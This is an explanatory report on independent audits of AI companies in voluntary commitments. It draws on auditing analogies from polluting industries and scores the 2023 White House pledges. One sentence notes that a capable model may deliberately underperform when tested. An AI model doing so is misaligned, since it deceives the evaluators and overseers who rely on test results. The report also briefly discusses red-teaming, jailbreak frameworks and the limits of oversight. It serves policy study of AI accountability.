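# Independent audits of AI systems in voluntary standards and international commitments

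## What an independent audit is, and what makes a call for one voluntary

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Donald Trump and promised to have independent outsiders judge whether their safety controls work, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing the audits, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. What such a promise requires of a company depends on what counts as an independent audit and on what happens if the company never gets one.

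Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have called for outside checks on AI systems since 2019 because outsiders lack information about these systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make large claims about safety that outsiders have few reliable ways to test. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help attackers and others mean little to non-specialists. A trusted outside auditor can instead examine the private material and report a conclusion that everyone else can use.

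An independent audit is a check of a system or organisation against written requirements or claims, called criteria, by a party that neither built it nor answers to those who did. The auditor judges the evidence against these criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants developed this kind of audit long before anyone applied it to AI. Under CGIAR's *External Auditing Guidelines* (2025), written for a network of agricultural research centres, an auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty, that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The auditor then gives an independent opinion under the applicable accounting standards. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.

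An AI audit needs one set of rules for the company and another for the auditor. The IAASB (2021), the board that sets international auditing standards, points out that readers of audited accounts must be confident that the auditor worked to a suitable standard. Both sets of rules were underdeveloped for AI at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors mostly worked under one-off confidential contracts and that professional standards were still at an early stage.

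Better rules would not close what accountants call the expectations gap. Much of the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there was no fraud, though auditors promise less than that. There is no obvious reason why readers of AI audits would be more careful.

### What an audit is not

People often use the word "audit" for work that lacks one of the parts in the definition. Most often, that work is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives usable help with six out of a hundred requests about making a toxin. That result can become evidence in an audit once somebody has written down the maximum acceptable number, but alone it doesn't show whether the company has met any requirement.

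Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. It can show that a safeguard can be broken but not that the safeguard is secure, since a team that fails to break it might have succeeded with more time or skill.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard, and it is normally based on an audit. The public sees the certificate, which may include little of the auditor's reasoning. Accreditation is a formal finding that the certification body itself is competent and impartial enough to issue certificates.

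An internal audit differs from an independent audit mainly in who does it. Internal auditors are company staff who check their colleagues' work against the company's rules and answer to the same board or management. The September accord calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor, each reporting to a board committee.

In quality control, these relationships are usually called first-, second- and third-party checks. In a first-party check, a company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the result, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. The bank has good reason to be strict about its own needs but little reason to look further. In a third-party check, the examiner is someone outside the deal. The label specifies who does the work but not what the work involves. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment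 in 2026* (2026), an explainer from a US policy group, "third-party assessment" covers outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. A call for third-party assessment may therefore be a call for much less than an audit.

Company staff can see nearly everything, but they work alongside the people they are judging and under the same pressure to release products. Outsiders are more credible but usually see much less. Many also depend on the company's goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, which Brundage and colleagues count as a potential conflict of interest. A fee does not by itself make an auditor answerable to the client, but the client can withdraw it.

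### Four things an auditor can examine

If a company sells an AI assistant to hospitals, an auditor could start with the model alone, which is the trained network that turns a question into an answer. The auditor could test, for example, whether the model invents drug doses or helps someone who wants to poison a patient.

The hospital, though, has bought a deployed system, which includes the model, its standing instructions, its filters, its link to patient records and whatever else the company has added to it. Even if the model works properly, the system can show one patient's file to another patient if the software that fetches the files is faulty.

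An auditor could examine the company's management system instead of its product. The management system is the policies, roles, processes and records by which the company runs and corrects its work. This auditor reads minutes and interviews staff to check, for example, whether a named person approved the risk assessment and whether anybody followed up when a nurse reported a wrong dose.

Or the auditor could check whether the company's own safety claims are true. If the company has announced that it tests every model for dangerous medical advice before release, the auditor would compare the announcement with the test logs and release dates. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did something similar when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

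A pass on one of these is little evidence of a pass on the rest. The hospital assistant could answer perfectly in testing and still leak records in use. The company could follow its management system correctly, with every form signed, and still approve a risk that most doctors would reject. Its claim to test every model could be true even if the models failed, since it never claimed that they passed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part as if it settled the matter for the whole. They add that danger can also come from a model the company uses only in-house, which no audit of its products would cover.

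Following up complaints is still some evidence, because it makes a company more likely to hear about the leak. But the inference is weak, and it gets weaker with time. The company may replace the model a week after the auditor leaves, so a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company. They also propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Wider audits cost more, however, and the researchers accept that an audit may reasonably cover only one part of the company, provided the auditor's conclusion reflects that scope.

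### Five questions, and one clause to try them on

Calls for audits vary so much in wording that it helps to ask the same questions about each: what the auditors examine, what criteria they use, who they are, what access they have, and who reads the result. These questions can be asked, for example, about an invented but fairly typical clause, "the company will engage independent experts to test its models".

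1. What do the auditors examine? "Its models" might mean every model the company trains or only the best-selling one, with or without the surrounding filters and tools, before release or a year afterwards. Management and public claims are outside the clause on any reading.

2. Against what criteria? There are none. If the experts report dangerous help on six requests out of a hundred, the company can call six a good score, and nobody can point to a line that it crossed. What the company has promised is an evaluation.

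3. Who are the auditors? The experts could be academics with no tie to the company, or they could be the consultants who designed its safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same complaint about the September accord, which has no definition of who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. The gap is real all the same: two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour.

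4. What access do they have? A public chat window would satisfy the clause. Testers with black-box access can send a model questions and see its answers, but cannot look inside it, and at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more than this. With training records and staff interviews, the same experts could ask why a safeguard failed and whether the company already knew.

5. Who reads the result? The clause contains no duty to write anything down, let alone publish it. The board might never hear of a bad finding, and neither might a customer.

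A company that does the minimum on each point can keep its promise in full by paying two consultants to spend an afternoon with the public version of one product and report their findings by phone. Giving a team of specialists six months inside its offices would fulfill the same promise.

A tighter clause could read, "Each year a firm with no other business with the company will examine whether the company followed its published safety policy for every model it trained, with access to test records and staff, and will publish its conclusion." This roughly answers all five questions. A company with a weak policy could still pass, because the auditor would check compliance with the policy but not judge its quality. Desai similarly warns that when major risks fall outside an assessor's scope, customers can mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the entire system.

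### What makes a call voluntary

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, and even a precisely worded clause can be one. The September accord is voluntary in this sense. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

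Voluntary documents come in several kinds, and they differ in how easily an outsider could catch a company that did nothing.

| Kind of document | What a company does under it | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Endorses a value, such as keeping AI systems open to audit | Very little, as there is no act or date to look for | The ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, 2019 |
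| Company pledge | Promises particular acts in its own name | Whether it did them, if it discloses enough | The White House commitments of July 2023 |
| Code with public reporting | Agrees to a list of practices and publishes an account of how it follows them | The company's own account, next to those of other companies | The G7 code of conduct, 2023 |
| Certifiable standard | Sets up its work to meet a written standard and pays an outside body to check | The certificate and what it covers | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, 2023 |
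| Code with a legal hook | Follows a code as one way of showing that it obeys a law | Whether it signed, and how the regulator responds | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 |

If a voluntary code is tied to a law, a company that declines to sign the code must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. Certification can be enforced by large customers, who can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate. Pledges rely mostly on companies' concern for their reputation.

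Starting with voluntary commitments has some advantages. Companies can agree to a pledge in weeks, and early habits of access and disclosure shape what later law can realistically demand. The signatories of the September accord were themselves open to later law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But audits cost money. If only the careful companies buy them, those companies carry an expense that their rivals avoid, and the public stays exposed to the developers that most needed checking.

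### An audit, a repair, a lower risk

A call for audits can succeed at three levels: an audit takes place, the company acts on the findings, and risk falls. Evidence that one of these happened is not evidence that the next did.

An audit should be easy to confirm from a report or at least the auditor's name, but developers have sometimes used outside evaluators without naming them. An audit that follows a promise also doesn't always happen because of it. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the September signatories were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

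Acting on the findings, or remediation, means fixing the problems that an audit or test has found. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny leads developers to do this. According to a paper by Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and the two institutes tested models rather than fully auditing a company. The evidence still supports outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show how thorough the fixes were, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests a tester tried without fixing how it responds to similar ones.

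It is much harder to find out whether risk fell. The worst harms are rare, so a period without one proves almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster and that good audits would cut this to 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is then about 90% without the audits (0.98 to the fifth power) and about 95% with them. Five years without a disaster is likely either way, so it would be weak evidence that the audits had helped, even if they had halved the yearly risk.

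Counting smaller failures in tests would give more data if the tests were good. But building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, and there is little agreement on the key risks. A capable model may also underperform on purpose when tested. Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones is also unreliable, because the companies that volunteer may have been more careful to begin with.

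Meanwhile, the models keep changing. If audits halve the danger from each model but the next model is three times as dangerous as the last, the company's risk rises by 50% over the year even though the audits worked. The fair comparison is with the same company in the same year without an audit, which nobody can observe.

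## Before July 2023: auditable AI as a principle, and the record of audits in other industries

Researchers who study polluting industries have come fairly close to comparing the same company in the same year with and without an audit, which nobody can observe directly for an AI company. They published their main results long before July 2023, when AI companies made their first joint pledges to the White House. The AI documents of those years mostly called for systems that could be audited, a weaker requirement than an audit itself.

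A company makes a system auditable by keeping the records an auditor would need, such as what data the system was trained on, which version ran each day and who approved each release. It can do everything a request for auditability asks without showing these records to anyone or being audited. Asking for the records still makes sense, because an auditor cannot reconstruct logs that were never kept.

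### What the early documents asked for

The first intergovernmental standard on AI was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which sets out five principles for anyone who deploys or operates an AI system. The OECD did not request audits in either the original text or the 2024 revision. The closest provision concerns traceability. Under the 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety, organisations should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that people can analyse a system's results and respond to inquiries. A separate one-sentence principle on accountability made organisations answerable for the proper working of their systems.

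In 2024 the OECD expanded the passage on traceability and moved it from safety to accountability. It fits better there because records can help outsiders establish who was responsible for a failure, as well as helping engineers find out why their own system failed. Neither version specifies who may inspect the records or what they may see, and a company could respond to an inquiry without showing any records. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though governments that adhere to one are expected to do their best to follow it.

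UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, uses the word "audit" and calls for technical and institutional designs that make AI systems auditable and traceable, particularly where the systems might conflict with human rights. It also calls on governments to set up a procedure for ethical impact assessments, above all for public authorities. In these assessments, an organisation tries to predict whom a system could harm and how to prevent it. Unlike an audit, this needs no criteria set in advance. The two can overlap, because UNESCO wants the oversight of these assessments to include external review of AI systems. It also wants the assessments to be open to the public "where appropriate".

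UNESCO encourages states to consider a certification mechanism that "might include different levels of audit", with regular monitoring and, if necessary, renewed certification. In the same paragraph, it warns against burdening small companies and research organisations. It also says public authorities should carry out self-assessments of their own systems. A government could follow nearly all of this advice and still leave every private developer unaudited, because UNESCO asks for audit mechanisms without setting a date or frequency for using them.

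NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is more practical. It is voluntary guidance from the US government's standards agency on how an organisation can find, measure and reduce the risks of its AI systems. One item recommends that the people who regularly assess a system be internal experts who were not its front-line developers "and/or independent assessors".

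Because of the "or", a company can satisfy this item without involving an outsider. If the company makes an AI assistant for hospitals, an engineer from its advertising team could check the medical team's work. This is better than having the medical team check itself, but the engineer has the same employer and may have the same boss, and the item has no rule about either. NIST accepted this substitute from the beginning. A comparison chart by BSA, a software industry group, quotes a passage from the first draft on weighing a system's benefits against its risks. The evaluator in that passage was "ideally" an independent third party or an expert who had not been a front-line developer.

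There is a reasonable case for having insiders assess AI systems, since they can usually see more than outsiders. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, adds that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent evaluations. NIST also wanted a framework that organisations of any size could use, and a small firm may be unable to pay an auditor. But NIST accepts that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

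A bigger problem for an auditor is that the framework has no pass mark. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Under one item the organisation documents its tolerance, and under another it demonstrates that a system's remaining risk does not exceed it. An auditor could check that the two documents exist and agree, but the framework provides no basis for objecting to a very high tolerance.

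Two schemes from the same period went beyond principles and guidance. Singapore's government launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022. It combines software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist about a company's processes. The company runs the tests on its own system and can show the report to customers. Singapore set no ethical standard for the system to meet, so at its launch AI Verify was a self-assessment tool that could supply evidence for an audit.

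IEEE CertifAIEd came closer to an audit. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, wrote criteria on accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. A trained outside assessor examines a particular system against them, and a certifier decides whether it earns the mark. But the scheme covers only organisations that apply. Comparable certification for a company's overall management of AI, under ISO/IEC 42001, did not exist until December 2023.

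### Responsible Care: a code that nobody outside checked

The chemical industry tried a voluntary code long before AI companies did, and for similar reasons. Nash notes that environmental codes of American trade associations have emerged only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another.

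The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose the target, and it could technically comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, with no outside verification required. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

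*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used this programme to test two theories. The hopeful theory is that a code can work without penalties because executives shame laggards, absorb new values at meetings and learn better methods from each other. The sceptical theory is that companies with bad records join to deflect criticism (adverse selection), and members then skip the expensive work because nobody can tell (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding: the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company can leave the effort to others.

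The two researchers used the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, a period that begins before the programme did. Their sample had 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because raw tonnage would have been misleading. A pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly benign one, such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, weighted by size, and used the change in this average from year to year to measure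 whether the company was improving.

Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry or belonged to a dirtier branch. Larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name, were also more likely to be members. The researchers found no evidence that membership made companies improve any faster.

This was not an experiment. The register did not measure safety at work or readiness for accidents, both of which the codes covered. If members taught their suppliers and customers better methods, as the codes required, outsiders would have improved too, and the comparison would have missed some of the benefit. Still, members had a six-year head start on the public promise, and that should have shown somewhere in their emissions.

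The industry later changed the programme. In a reply to the findings quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it pointed to a modernised management system and a new compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later became more positive. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he describes later research in which participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. Outside verification may have contributed, but several things changed at once, so the research cannot isolate its effect.

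### ISO 14001: a voluntary standard with outside auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and sites must undergo an outside audit to be certified. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes how sites work but doesn't limit their emissions. The two therefore allow a rough comparison between a voluntary programme with auditors and one without.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of ISO 14001 in 2005, both on American sites that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. In one, which covered about 3,700 sites, those that joined ISO 14001 went on to comply better with government regulations. In the other, which covered more than 3,000 sites, certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did. Cleaner companies might have been more likely to seek certification, but the results held after the researchers accounted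 for each site's earlier record and used statistical methods to correct for the choice to join.

Potoski and Prakash called ISO 14001 a programme with a "weak sword" because it requires outside audits but does not require sites to publish the findings. Certification was still associated with lower emissions, which is encouraging for voluntary audits. But the audits may not explain the whole difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. The two programmes attracted different companies, and Potoski and Prakash suspected that the ISO certificate's good reputation gave sites a reason to do the work. Government inspectors also monitored all of these sites, certified or not.

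### Gujarat: what happens when the polluter hires the auditor

Neither programme shows how far an auditor's findings can be trusted. Testing that requires someone to repeat the auditor's measurements. Economists arranged this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

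Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited in three different seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent its findings to the plant and the regulator. The system looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Plants that did not submit an audit risked closure.

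However, the plant chose and paid the auditor, so auditors could expect to get more work if they were known to be lenient and to lose a client if they reported a violation. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

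The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the usual ones.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| The fee | Whatever the two agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
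| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely in practice | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeat a random 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the readings match the rechecks |

These changes depended on one another. A higher fee alone would have let auditors keep the extra money without doing more work, and rechecks alone would have left them competing for clients who wanted a lenient report. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee too low, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

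Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual rules, without warning the auditors. The clearest evidence is for airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously similar, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Many auditors apparently wrote down a number slightly under the limit regardless of actual emissions, which spared them from measuring and drew no attention.

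Across all pollutants, 56% of the true readings under the usual rules were within the limit, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

Under the new rules, auditors became about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution when the central fund paid them than when the plant did, so the arrival of more honest firms does not explain the improvement.

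Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, at the plants under the new rules but not elsewhere. But the researchers had not randomised the timing of the bonus, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

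About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual rules. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

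The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit afterwards. How the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It issued a closure warning or had the power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was over the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest audit.

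The researchers estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The study also covered only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have found ways to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Which lessons carry over to voluntary audits

The law required the Gujarat audits, and pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but the conflict of interest is common to both. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists wherever outside auditors work, and in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The conflict is probably worse when audits are voluntary, because an AI company with no legal duty to be audited can choose to have no auditor, while a Gujarat plant that disliked its auditor had to find another one.

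Duflo and colleagues say recent American history, including the failures of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, suggests that reputation is not enough to keep auditors honest without oversight. They grant that it counts for more where a few large firms dominate auditing, and a well-known firm has reason not to risk its name for one client. Gujarat's safeguards, which included qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, resemble the independence rules since proposed for AI auditors. Fabrication was still widespread there because hardly anyone checked.

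Rechecking would be the easiest part of the reform for AI companies to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests without telling the auditor which fifth. The second team would need access to the same version of the model, so the company would have to preserve it, and the tests would have to be precise enough for two teams to get comparable results. An audit based only on impressions from interviews with managers would be hard to recheck.

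Companies could also agree, without a law, to pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors, though any company could leave the fund after a bad report. Randomly assigning new auditors every year would be wasteful, since a team might need months to understand a large AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases, giving the example of a financial auditor who has to learn a client's books.

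The fall in pollution is the finding that applies least well to voluntary audits. Plants polluted less because a regulator that could cut off their electricity would read the audits. If a voluntary audit goes only to the company's board, the board decides what consequences a bad result has. Publishing the audit could let customers and investors respond as well, and the ISO 14001 studies give some reason to think that reputation can motivate real work, at least among companies that already face inspections.

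The value of an audit program also depends on which companies take part. Roughly 30% of the plants in the Gujarat trial filed no audit in a given year, even though the official penalty was closure. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the data suggest that under the usual rules especially dirty plants were less likely to file. In Responsible Care, dirtier companies were more likely to join, and membership did not subject them to any outside check. Companies that most want protection from criticism may likewise join a voluntary AI audit if it is easy to pass and avoid it if it is hard.

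## July 2023: the first White House commitments and how companies scored

Companies did not have to pass a check to join AI developers' first joint pledge or to remain in it. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes it as the sixteenth company.

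The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it);
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
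6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first and fourth commitments involve outside checks. Under the first, companies promised a programme of red-teaming "including drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of the models it covered. Under the fourth, they promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes to "incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

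Public descriptions made these clauses sound stronger than they were. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, described some of the commitments as calling for third-party oversight. The September announcement promised testing before release, partly by independent experts. The commitments themselves have the experts contribute to a programme that the company designs and runs, and set no deadline for their work.

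### The five questions

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as a model stronger than GPT-4. Fist (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. The promise of red-teaming, including by outsiders, therefore covered none of the models that people were already using when the first companies signed.

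The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This made more sense for a company like Cohere, which could release its most advanced model yet without overtaking OpenAI. But the clause would not cover a cheaper model slightly weaker than its maker's best, even if it became the company's most popular product.

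The companies agreed to pay attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; and risks to society such as bias. They set no criteria for how much danger in any of these areas would be too much. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments also left open how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. Senior managers might not hear the results before making that decision.

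The commitments required the experts to be independent but did not define independence, require any qualifications, or guarantee any access. Ee and O'Brien asked whether outsiders would get the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that might still change in training.

The companies promised somewhat more on the last question, who reads the result. Their public reports were supposed to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. However, each company would write its own report, and the outside experts did not have to publish or sign anything. Nobody had to give an independent conclusion on whether the company had kept its promise.

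### The Frontier Model Forum

The second commitment also required companies to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. In their joint announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised an advisory board and invited others to take part. One aim, which Ee and O'Brien quote, was to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety".

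Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum. Its *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 on a framework for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

This kind of cooperation could improve audits, because developers could test for attacks that others discover, and common methods would make results easier to compare. But the Forum answers to the companies whose models it studies, so it cannot be their independent auditor.

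### How researchers scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, which required 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not news reports, leaks or outside analysis. They searched company documents by hand, then used an AI search tool to find more.

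For indicators about a particular model, the researchers chose the company's flagship. Two of them independently scored every item, citing a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The researchers called this substantial, although random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time. They blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments.

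The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple had the lowest, at 13%, which is also the easiest score to work out by hand:

| Commitment | Points available | Apple's points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 0 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 1 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
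| Model weight security | 3 | 0 | |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 0 | |
| Watermarking | 4 | 0 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 1 | A technical report on its models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 2 | Papers on AI safety; work on privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | |
| Total | 30 | 4 | |

Four divided by 30 is 13.3%. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting makes up 23% of the total and third-party reporting less than 7%. A company could therefore score quite well overall without giving outsiders a way to report flaws.

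Some of Apple's zeros were near misses. Apple described red-teaming by staff and outsiders, but did not name the risks they had looked for. Its bug bounty covered the computing system behind its AI, but not the AI itself. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had more than 15.

Companies averaged 34% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. That average is probably too harsh, because the commitment let companies either create a new bounty, contest or prize or add AI to an existing bug bounty, while Wang and colleagues gave one point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta did one of the two and got half marks. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise in full, and the average rises to 50%. Even so, the other eight had no qualifying scheme, and such schemes work only if outsiders know about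 them.

The headline average for model weight security is 17%, but the average in the paper's detailed tables is 23%. The difference comes from Palantir's score. Palantir has full marks in the tables because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, and counting it as zero gives 17%.

Companies also received automatic points for watermarking if their flagship models produced no sound or images. Of the 256 points in the tables, 36 came from requirements that did not apply. Excluding those requirements hardly changes the overall result, since the companies earned 220 of the remaining 444 points, or just under 50%.

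### Which companies let outsiders red-team their models

The indicator closest to an independent audit is external red-teaming. To get the point, a company had to describe an organised exercise and what the outsiders did in it. A bug bounty did not count. Eight companies got the point. The "Challenge" in the table is the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.

| Company | Point | Evidence |
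|---|---|---|
| Adobe | No | Worked with outside security researchers, but not in an organised exercise |
| Amazon | No | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | Worked with outside biosecurity experts; joined the Challenge |
| Apple | No | Included outsiders, with too little detail |
| Cohere | Yes | Joined the Challenge |
| Google | Yes | Worked with a few independent groups; joined the Challenge |
| IBM | No | Used an outside company but did not describe its work |
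| Inflection | No | Commissioned outside experts but did not describe their work |
| Meta | Yes | Worked with outside experts; joined the Challenge |
| Microsoft | No | Was building capacity for outside testing; unclear whether outsiders had tested its models |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined the Challenge |
| OpenAI | Yes | Set up a network of outside experts |
| Palantir | No | None |
| Salesforce | No | Reported two outside exercises, with too little detail |
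| Scale AI | Yes | Joined the Challenge |
| Stability AI | Yes | Joined the Challenge |

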